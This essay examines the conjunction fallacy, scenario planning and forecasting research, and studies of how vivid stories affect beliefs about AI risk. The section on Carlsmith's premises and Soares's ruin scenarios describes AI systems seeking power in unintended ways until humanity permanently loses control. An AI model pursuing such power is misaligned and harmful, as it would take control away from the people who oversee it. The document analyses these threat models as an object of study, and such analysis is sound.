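The famous 85% is a poor guide to how often people make this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to provoke the error, and they warn against using the results to estimate how common it is. Marshall and Meins had three groups of British psychology students rate statements about Linda and similar characters from 0 to 100. Depending on the character, 22% to 37% of the first group rated the combination above at least one of its parts. The range was 40% to 49% in the second group and 67% to 74% in the third. All three groups came from the same university, and Marshall and Meins found no obvious explanation for the differences.

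The second group had also rated the statements earlier, when they knew only the characters' names. At that stage, only 13% to 21% made the error. The description more than doubled the rate, as the theory of representativeness predicts.

The same students made the error in a game of chance, where there was no personality to match. In one round, a single player had to draw a green chip from a bag in which 30 of the 120 chips were green, a chance of 25%. The opposing team had two players, one with 90 green chips out of 120 and the other with 30. Both had to draw green, a chance of about 19%. In the three studies, 60%, 55% and 72% of the adults thought the team was more likely to win. The strong player seems to have distracted them from the weak one. One very convincing step in a scenario could likewise distract an audience from a weak step, although Marshall and Meins did not test scenarios.

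They also tried to slow people down by having them think aloud. Errors about characters fell from 2.1 to 1.8 out of three, while errors in the game of chance did not change reliably. The students always thought aloud in the second half of the session, when they judged different characters, so practice or easier questions could also explain the small improvement. By contrast, conjunction errors were rare in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, a 2026 study in which 41 people judged combinations of abstract visual features.

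Researchers still disagree about what people respond to when they make the error. Katya Tentori and her collaborators think it is confirmation, meaning how much the evidence raises the probability of the added detail. Linda's student politics, for example, make it more probable that she is a feminist. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, noticed that the confirmed details in Tentori's experiments were also relevant to the topic of conversation. When they made a detail relevant without changing its probability or its degree of confirmation, more people committed the fallacy. *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence* (2019) sets out another theory, that people respond to how well the parts of a statement fit together. Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that both the confirmation and the coherence accounts have odd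 consequences in cases nobody has tested yet.

A skilled writer chooses details that fit the characters, bear on the question and are consistent with each other. The competing theories all predict that such details will make a story seem more likely than it is. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because the experiments used statements with one or two added details, and a published scenario may have hundreds.

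### When a detail is informative

Some details are evidence and should change a reader's mind. In the bakery story, a report that the council has already approved the supermarket raises the probability that the bakery will close. A prediction that the council will approve it can look almost the same on the page, but it adds another event that has to happen for the story to come true.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* that the conjunction rule assumes everyone has the same knowledge, whereas people who hear a description normally expect to learn something from it. The researchers therefore measure likelihood by how little an event would surprise someone. Four heads in a row might make us suspect a biased coin, but four heads followed by two tails looks ordinary, so the longer sequence is "likelier" on this measure. They prove that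 such cases always exist. When they reworded the usual problems to remove the possibility of learning, the conjunction effect became smaller.

This may well describe what many people are doing, but it does not make their answers good estimates of probability. Tversky and Kahneman had discussed surprise in 1983. Hearing that a tennis champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that she lost the first set and won the match, but it would be absurd to bet on the second report rather than the first. A reader deciding how much to prepare for a possible future is in the same position as someone placing that bet.

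A better defence is that a detail can reveal a cause the reader had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students for the probability of a flood in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked others about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The first group's average estimate was 2.2%, and the second group's was 3.1%. Perhaps the first group did not think of earthquakes. If so, their estimate was too low, and the longer version gave its readers useful information.

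Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own remarks support the idea that added detail works partly by reminding people of a cause. They found that a motive has more effect when it is not obvious, and they suspected that the result for oil was weak because a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

The experiment with the forecasters therefore shows that at least one group misjudged the risk, but not which one. For this reason, a reader commenting on the *conjunction fallacy* page of the discussion site LessWrong complains that knowing about the error leaves him "pretty helpless". Tversky and Kahneman allow for either mistake, saying that people overestimate events that fit a picture, underestimate events that do not, or do both.

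When a story reveals an overlooked route to an outcome, readers should raise their estimate for the outcome, not just for the story. Someone who now gives the earthquake and flood 3.1% must give a deadly flood from any cause at least 3.1%. If their earlier estimate of 2.2% for a deadly flood covered only storms and burst dams, their new estimate should be around 5%.

### Eight steps and five stories

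A long story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a story about another bakery has eight steps: a supermarket chain applies to build on the bypass, the council agrees, the shop opens, weekday customers leave the bakery, its sales fall below its costs, the landlord refuses to lower the rent, no buyer comes forward, and the baker closes. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 17%.

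A reader who finds every step likely may well feel that the whole story is likely. Tversky and Kahneman cite several earlier studies in which people overestimated the probability of combined events. People can do this without committing the conjunction fallacy. A reader who gives the story 60% and the closure 70% has obeyed the rule but still badly overrated the story. Critics make a similar charge against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress.

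Small changes in the probability of each step also have a large effect on the total. Eight steps at 90% each give 43%, while eight at 70% give 6%. Few people can tell from a story whether a step deserves 70% or 90%, so 17% is only a rough guide for a chain like this.

Now suppose that the bakery could close in four other ways, beginning with an illness, an oven fire, a lease dispute or a long closure of the high street. Each story has eight steps at 80%, so each has a 17% chance of happening. If all five stories are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.83⁵, or about 40%. The bakery therefore has about a 60% chance of closing, even though each story is probably wrong.

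Independence matters a great deal here. The same five stories can give very different totals:

| How the five stories are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| They all happen or all fail together | 17% |
| They share their first four steps and then go separate ways | 38% |
| They are independent | 60% |
| No two of them can both happen | 84% |

In the second row, the shared steps have a 41% chance of happening, so the stories that begin with those steps can't have a combined chance above 41%, however many there are.

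It is a mistake to believe the supermarket story because it is detailed, but it is also a mistake to conclude that the bakery is safe because the story has only a 17% chance. Tversky and Kahneman warned about the second mistake too, arguing that judging probabilities by means of scenarios favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

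### Multiplying the premises of AI risk

Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these mistakes their opponents are making. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument for one kind of catastrophe into six premises. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
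|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
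| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total was therefore about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. The method lets a critic see where to disagree, which is the merit Millett claimed for probabilities in scenario planning. Someone who gives the third and fifth premises 70% instead of 40% gets a total of about 16%. AI agents have improved so much since 2021 that the first premise now looks far more likely than 65%. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives about 10%.

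Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thinks that this way of reasoning tends to produce probabilities that are too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

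One surprising result does not prove that 2% was unreasonable, but Yudkowsky gives three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tends to produce an estimate that is too low. First, when people estimate a later stage, they do not fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances in the fifth should go up. Second, people are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 80% will give every ten-step argument a probability of 11% or less, whatever it is about. Third, a list of stages may leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome.

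These objections apply to Carlsmith's argument to different degrees. He states each probability as conditional on the earlier premises, but it is hard to know whether he, or anyone else, has really imagined a world where those premises are true. If AI systems had already caused enormous damage by seeking power, the failure of safeguards would make a permanent loss of control more likely, but the damage might also frighten governments into acting in time to prevent that loss. Reluctance to assign probabilities near certainty seems a smaller problem, since he gives the last premise 95%.

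The complaint about missing routes is the most important. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of disaster from AI, argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that the arrival of very capable AI could end in ruin in many ways, while a good result requires several things to go right together. For example, the technical problem of aligning AI with human purposes has to be solvable in time, and the organisations that build AI have to act well. If survival required eight such successes, each with an 80% chance, its overall chance would be 17%, which would make the optimistic scenario the unlikely one.

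The same multiplication can make either disaster or survival look improbable, depending on which one the writer breaks into steps. It is misleading if the outcome could happen without some of those steps. Carlsmith's premises are much broader than the steps of a story. "Some systems seek power and cause enormous damage" covers thousands of possible stories, so his estimate can include a route he doesn't describe. His total does leave out other kinds of catastrophe, such as those people cause by misusing AI, and anything after 2070.

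Soares's argument is strongest if the routes to ruin are separate. People can easily count one route several times under different names. They also tend to give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than they would give the whole, an error known as subadditivity. If every route passes through Carlsmith's third premise, listing more of them cannot raise the total above the probability of that premise. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's 40% for it and treats the first two premises as certain would need to find a route that avoids the third to justify a risk above 40%.

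## Does imagining several futures improve judgment?

Someone who has read one convincing story about the future may stop looking for others, so the usual advice is to imagine several different futures. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) still give this advice to executives who want to be ready for things they cannot yet see.

People recommend imagining several futures for two reasons. The first is readiness, as Kahn believed that scenarios could provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). The second is better judgment, since people who have imagined alternatives should be less sure of their favourite scenario.

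"Better judgment" can mean more coherent or more accurate judgment, and imagining several futures can affect the two differently. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call judgments coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and correspondent, or accurate, if they agree with what happened. Someone who gives the village bakery a 1% chance of closing and a 99% chance of surviving is coherent, even if it closes the next week.

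### Why the total can exceed 100%

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory, which explains subadditivity, or why the parts of an event can add up to more than the whole. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A as a share of the total:

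P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If "the bakery closes" has a support of 2 for some reader and "the bakery stays open" has 8, the reader gives closure a probability of 2/10, or 20%. Suppose someone replaces "the bakery closes" with "the bakery closes because of a supermarket, an illness, a fire or anything else." Each item brings something to mind, so the support for the list might come to 4. The reader's probability of closure then rises to 4/12, or 33%, although the list covers the same futures as before. Tversky and Koehler called this kind of rewording unpacking.

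The same effect can push a total above 100% when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the bakery must close, carry on as it is or become a café, and each outcome has a support of 4 when the reader thinks about it by name. A reader who kept all three in mind would give each 4/12, or 33%. But a reader thinking about closure tends to lump the other two together as "anything else", which might have a support of only 6 instead of 8. Closure then gets 4/10, or 40%. If the reader judges the other two outcomes the same way, the total is 120%. With only two outcomes there is nothing to lump together, so under the theory the total stays at 100%.

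If the three estimates add up to 120%, at least one of them is too high. The total doesn't show which one, or whether the reader's estimates were any better before.

### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting and scoring political experts' forecasts. In a review with the same title as Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte describes how Tetlock divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and question their own views, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. The foxes forecast more accurately. If hedgehogs do badly because they consider too few possibilities, an exercise that makes them consider more should help.

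Tetlock tried this with specialists and experts from other fields, on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, participants began with the general idea of a break-up and explored increasingly specific versions. For example, Quebec might secede, after which the Atlantic provinces might keep close ties with Ontario while Alberta drew closer to the United States.

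Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It). Tetlock's explanation, which is close to support theory, is that vivid images and plausible plots make it increasingly hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. LeCompte adds that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

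Accuracy seems to have suffered too, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte calls this evidence limited, and the Canadian case shows why. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. If a few more had voted yes, the experts who raised their estimates might have looked right, though the total of 158% would have been wrong either way.

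The exercise did the most harm to foxes who specialised in the country concerned. Caplan says hedgehogs avoided this harm because they scoffed at odd hypotheticals, while foxes took them seriously. A specialist presumably knows enough to think of a way almost any of them could happen. That fits Connell and Keane's finding that a story seems more plausible when a reader can think of more ways to connect its events.

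The two groups also differed in what they did once they learned that their totals were too high. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had arrived at during the exercise. The invented figures below show both corrections in their pure form:

| Outcome | Before | After | Hedgehog's correction | Fox's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
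| Canada stays together | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 15% | 45% | 15% | 28% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 5% | 33% | 5% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% | 100% |

The fox now puts the chance of some kind of break-up at 49% instead of 20%, without having learned anything new about Canada. Dividing every figure by 1.58 makes the estimates add up to 100%, but if the exercise inflated some outcomes more than others, that distortion remains. The hedgehog's correction instead discards anything useful the exercise turned up, such as a route to secession that the expert had overlooked.

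### Alternatives that weaken the first story

Other researchers have found that imagining alternatives can have the intended effect. In *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997) had people construct one or more causal scenarios and then judge how likely a particular one was. The judgment depended on how many scenarios people had constructed and, in a second experiment, on how likely those scenarios were. The researchers concluded that people "prune" the possibilities by checking them for consistency and looking for the leading contenders. If so, a far-fetched alternative would do little to weaken people's belief in a favourite story, because they would soon discard the alternative.

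This is compatible with Tetlock's result. Suppose a reader has to estimate how likely each possible main cause would be if the bakery closed. After thinking about alternatives, the reader might lower the supermarket's probability from 70% to 50% and give illness 40% and fire 30%. The reader is now less attached to the first story, but the probabilities add up to 120%.

It may also matter who writes the alternatives. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, reviewed earlier experiments. People became less confident in their predictions when they had to write the alternative scenarios themselves, as in the work of Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas, and more confident when researchers gave them finished ones. Newby-Clark and his co-authors suggest that people find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. The pattern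 rests on only five studies, which differed in other ways, but if it holds, publishing a set of scenarios to make readers less certain may have the opposite effect. The review found only four studies on accuracy. Alternatives improved predictions in one, made them worse in another and made no difference in two.

Newby-Clark and colleagues ran experiments on how people forecast when they will finish a task. People are usually too optimistic about this, and the researchers could check every prediction by telephoning participants a few days after the deadline.

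In the first experiment, 78 students each wrote a realistic, best-case or worst-case scenario of how they would complete a university assignment. The realistic scenarios were much like the best cases. They mentioned 0.5 problems on average, compared with 0.1 in the best cases and 5.9 in the worst cases. Students who wrote a worst case said that, if it came true, they would finish about 0.7 days after the deadline. They still predicted that they would actually finish 1.4 days before it, which was no more cautious than the other students' predictions. In the end, 20% of the students missed the deadline, though none had expected to.

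Because a worst case may be too extreme to take seriously, students in the second experiment wrote three scenarios in a row, and the only rule was that each had to differ from the ones before. The later scenarios were more pessimistic, but only the first had any bearing on the students' final predictions. On average, students predicted they would finish 1.8 days early, and they actually finished 1.0 days early. Their third scenarios had implied 0.9 days, which was much closer than their final predictions, yet they rated the plausibility of these scenarios at only 3.0 out of 10, against 8.0 for the first.

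In the third experiment, some students wrote the worst case first, others wrote the best case first, and a control group wrote no scenarios. All three groups made similar predictions and were similarly overoptimistic. A fourth experiment, on tax returns, varied how plausible the scenarios were. People paid more attention to an optimistic scenario when it was plausible, but they disregarded pessimistic scenarios whether or not they were plausible.

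The fifth experiment suggests why: people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long *someone else* would take. The students apparently ignored their own pessimistic scenarios because they wanted to finish early and believed they could. Readers of a scenario about society have less control over the outcome, so they may behave more like people predicting for someone else. Participants in the British workshops on AI did so when they expected the job losses they feared. But company managers judging a scenario in which their own strategy fails are in much the same position as the students.

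### Scenario training against probability training

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test. From 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran on its own forecasters. In the first year, the team randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

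Forecasters on the scenario course learned to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Those on the probability course learned to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend trends over time and watch for errors such as overconfidence and ignoring base rates.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a question with two outcomes, scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not.

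Scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. The table shows scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. They are simple averages across people who worked alone, people who could see the spread of others' forecasts, and people who worked in teams:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
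| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when forecasters knew least and had most to gain from thinking about what might happen. Later, those who had taken the course did hardly better than those with no training. Mellers and her co-authors did not test this pattern separately, so it is only suggestive. In the second year, they kept probability training and dropped the scenario course.

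Thinking about more futures helped these forecasters slightly, although it had misled Tetlock's experts. One likely reason is that the course taught them not to predict too much change, write incoherent scenarios, or assign probabilities that add up to more than 100% when exactly one outcome must happen. These are largely the errors that Tetlock had found in his earlier exercises. It also helped that most questions had only two outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, so a forecaster who gave one outcome 90% was also giving the other 10%. Forecasters also saw their scores and could revise their estimates as often as they liked.

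The tournament therefore does not show that imagining futures alone makes people more accurate, since the course combined it with several other things. It is also weak evidence about long-range scenarios. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so forecasters misled by a good story soon saw how events turned out, but people judging a scenario set ten years ahead get no such quick correction.

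### Accuracy and readiness for surprise

One question in the tournament shows why some planners care about more than accuracy. In September 2011 forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

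An organisation can prepare well for an event it correctly considers improbable. One bad score doesn't make the forecasts unreasonable, but a coast guard that prepared only for likely events would have been unready.

Derbyshire and colleagues designed their experiment with this second aim in mind. In standard Intuitive Logics, planners draw diagrams of the forces behind an outcome and then choose the two most extreme values that are "still plausible". The researchers suspected that the word "plausible" keeps people close to past experience, so they replaced it with "surprising". As described earlier, people who gave "surprising" values for British house prices produced a much wider range.

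The individual estimates show how far the word moved them. Everyone knew that the typical house cost £264,244 in August 2021, and they had to give high and low values for a year later. These are the average answers, with the two figures in each cell coming from people who saw a simple diagram and people who saw a complex one:

| Word in the question | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £299,000 / £316,000 | £233,000 / £231,000 |
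| Plausible | £316,000 / £311,000 | £216,000 / £228,000 |
| Surprising | £366,000 / £403,000 | £192,000 / £191,000 |

Complex diagrams made no reliable difference to the range, although the researchers had expected them to widen it because more causes leave more room for unexpected effects. Changing a single word had a larger effect than adding causes to the diagram. A questionnaire at the end suggested that people understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

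The result for COVID-19 deaths is less reliable. On average, people who saw the simple diagram put the "surprising" high at about 41,000 deaths in a month, compared with about 13,000 among those who saw the complex one. The standard deviation in the first group was 124,000, so a few very large guesses probably produced most of the difference.

The value of the wider ranges is also unclear. People asked for surprising numbers will give more extreme ones, and they could do so without any new idea of how those numbers might come about. The researchers also did not test whether wider ranges lead to better preparation. A planner could get an even wider range by asking for absurd values, but preparation depends on whether somebody can describe how the extreme outcome could happen and act in advance.

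But forecasting has its own problems with rare events. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews methods including expert judgment, statistical models and prediction markets, and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them. It also considers scenario planning problematic for this purpose.

Tetlock himself now favours combining the two approaches. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) return to their earlier proposal for doing so. As Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball* summarises it, policymakers would receive a range of conceivable futures and regular updates on which of them is likely to emerge. Forecasts of nearer events would show which futures deserve more attention.

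The experiments suggest some precautions for readers of scenarios. Before reading a report with five AI scenarios, a reader could write down a probability for the outcome that matters most, such as a serious accident by 2030. Afterwards, the reader could give each scenario a probability, add a sixth entry for "none of these", and make the six add up to 100%. The sixth entry will often deserve the largest share, because five detailed stories cover only a small part of what could happen. A reader who now thinks an accident is more likely should be able to name the fact or the overlooked route to an accident that raised the estimate; otherwise, the increase probably comes from having imagined the accident five times.

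## Do vivid stories change what readers believe about AI risk?

A vivid story about AI usually makes readers more worried. There is less evidence that it changes how likely they think a disaster is, and almost none on whether it helps them tell a well-grounded scenario from a baseless one. A scenario can frighten people without persuading all of them that it is plausible, as one AI scenario did in the British workshops.

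### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call a reader's absorption in a story "transportation". The reader's attention, feelings and mental images centre on the events, and real-world facts become harder to recall. Green and Brock suggest that this can change beliefs because absorbed readers argue less with the story, experience the events almost as if they had lived through them, and grow attached to the characters. The first of these effects matters most for scenarios, because readers find weak steps by arguing. Someone caught up in the baker's troubles may not ask whether the council would really approve the supermarket.

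Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". In their first experiment, 97 students read a story, adapted from a true account, about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Afterwards, the more absorbed readers thought violence more likely than the less absorbed readers did, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

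Green and Brock tested whether people who already expect violence find such a story more absorbing. They asked another 50 people about their beliefs five to nine weeks before giving them the story. Those beliefs did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted how much some of the beliefs changed. In a later experiment with 258 people, instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with what the story implied. This is fair evidence that absorption causes some of the change.

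The evidence on counter-arguing is weaker. Green and Brock asked 69 students to circle any passage that rang false, and the more absorbed students circled fewer. But noticing a false note may break a reader's absorption, so cause and effect could run the other way. The story was also largely true, so the circles measured doubt rather than skill at finding mistakes. The absorbed readers accepted passages more readily, but the experiment cannot show whether they were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones.

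Telling readers that a story is invented seems to make little difference. Green and Brock presented the story to some students as fact and to others as fiction, and the two groups were about equally absorbed and ended up with similar beliefs. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017), 1,742 people read short stories labelled as based on true or fictional events, and the label did not change how they read.

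Readers also pick up false facts from fiction. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, gave students stories that contained factual errors and later tested their knowledge. Neither warning the students about errors nor giving them simpler texts, which left them more attention for checking, reduced their reliance on the stories. They relied on the stories less when they had to look for an error after every sentence, but even then, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013), they repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed.

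Few people would read a long scenario one sentence at a time, so a reader could easily pick up an invented figure, such as the number of chips a company owns. However, *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* raises the possibility that stories direct readers' attention to how events connect, making them less likely to remember incidental details.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Readers can also help write a story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. A language model then writes an opening in which an event from that future affects them, and it also works out the likely consequences and plans a plot. As the participant continues the story, the program suggests short phrases, which they can accept or ignore.

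Neither of the two experiments was about AI risk. In the first, 1,007 Americans took part in a study of science funding, and those using the program wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of funding cuts. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read a story on the topic by an expert, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the personal stories scored, in standard deviations:

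| Topic | Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Support for policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | How close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Support for policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy attitudes much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked different policy questions in the second experiment. The expert's science story was also hopeful, about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the satellite story described an attack.

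Some participants seem to have learned facts that can justify a higher estimate of a risk. One wrote that "a lot of what I use works on these systems", and many others mentioned everyday services, such as card payments, that they had not associated with satellites.

Specific details also drew objections. The 14-month wait was among the things participants most often praised and also among those they most often criticised. In the satellite study, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet that study found the larger change in attitudes, so a story can shift an audience's views even when many of its members doubt it.

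The researchers measured closeness and policy support right after the task, but did not ask participants how likely they thought the events were. They also did not test the program on a risk they knew to be baseless. They acknowledge that the program could make invented risks feel personal too, so greater closeness is not evidence of better judgment.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Studies of AI risk itself have used shorter texts and measured different outcomes. Two measured concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours project led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim, and others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. All of them increased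 concern, but the stories about one victim increased it more. The estimated difference was only 0.06, which would be small on any ordinary rating scale. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and vividness accounted statistically for the difference.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future rather than drawn from news reports, which is weak evidence against the idea that people dismiss anything that sounds like science fiction. However, the study could not show whether readers responded to the strength of the case or to the horror of the death.

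The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, present harms such as discrimination, or possible benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people still worried more about present harms. This is good evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems. The university says participants could distinguish theoretical dangers from tangible ones, but telling kinds of risk apart is a different skill from telling good arguments from bad ones about the same risk.

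In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition. Each of 1,063 people answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The test did not measure concern or belief. It used 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

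A forced choice only ranks the messages. Someone could think extinction quite likely and still choose the message about children every time, because it gives them a clearer reason to sign a petition. The test also complicates the advice to be vivid, since personal drama evidently does not always help, at least in a single sentence. One of the least successful messages was a short first-person story about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real.

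Kestin and Soares (2026) measured perceived probability in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a short talk and then had a longer conversation with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

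The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven broad ranges, so the median could only move in jumps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Confidence rose too, and so did agreement that the risk should be a global priority, from 93% to 96%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher probability | Gave a lower probability | Average change, in percentage points |
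|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern fits both explanations, because newcomers have the most to learn from a good argument but also the least knowledge to help them resist a bad one. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Some people may also have felt they ought to report a change after an hour on the subject. The result is still some evidence, but only of how one willing audience responded to one side's case, with challenges from a moderator.

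Only one of these studies, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, included anything like a baseless argument. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote it. People gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. Ten were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh, introduced in the same way, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

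The irrelevant argument about music ranked third for being compelling but third from last for raising probabilities, ahead of two genuine arguments. The rankings are unreliable, though, because each argument had only about 45 readers. Some readers may also have rated the music argument compelling because they found its claim about music convincing, not because they thought it had anything to do with extinction. AI Impacts itself calls the survey "small and scrappy".

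The same survey shows why ratings of an argument should not be treated as beliefs. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. In the main round, 65% of people did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3%. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. These short counterarguments influenced the direction of change more than the choice of argument did. Stories usually leave out counterarguments, because interrupting a story with objections would stop it from being absorbing.

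### When a scenario sounds like a film

A familiar plot can also make a scenario seem less plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have helped people picture AI takeover, but have also left them with the impression that it belongs in the same category as superhero villains. If so, readers may reject a well-supported account of losing control of AI because it resembles a film they have seen.

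In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described the mistake of generalising from fictional evidence. People who bring up *The Terminator* when discussing AI don't think it happened, but they reason from it as though it were a historical case. A screenwriter chooses events because they make a good film, so the film isn't evidence of how often such events would occur. Even people who disbelieve the story may wrongly start from its picture of AI and then adjust it.

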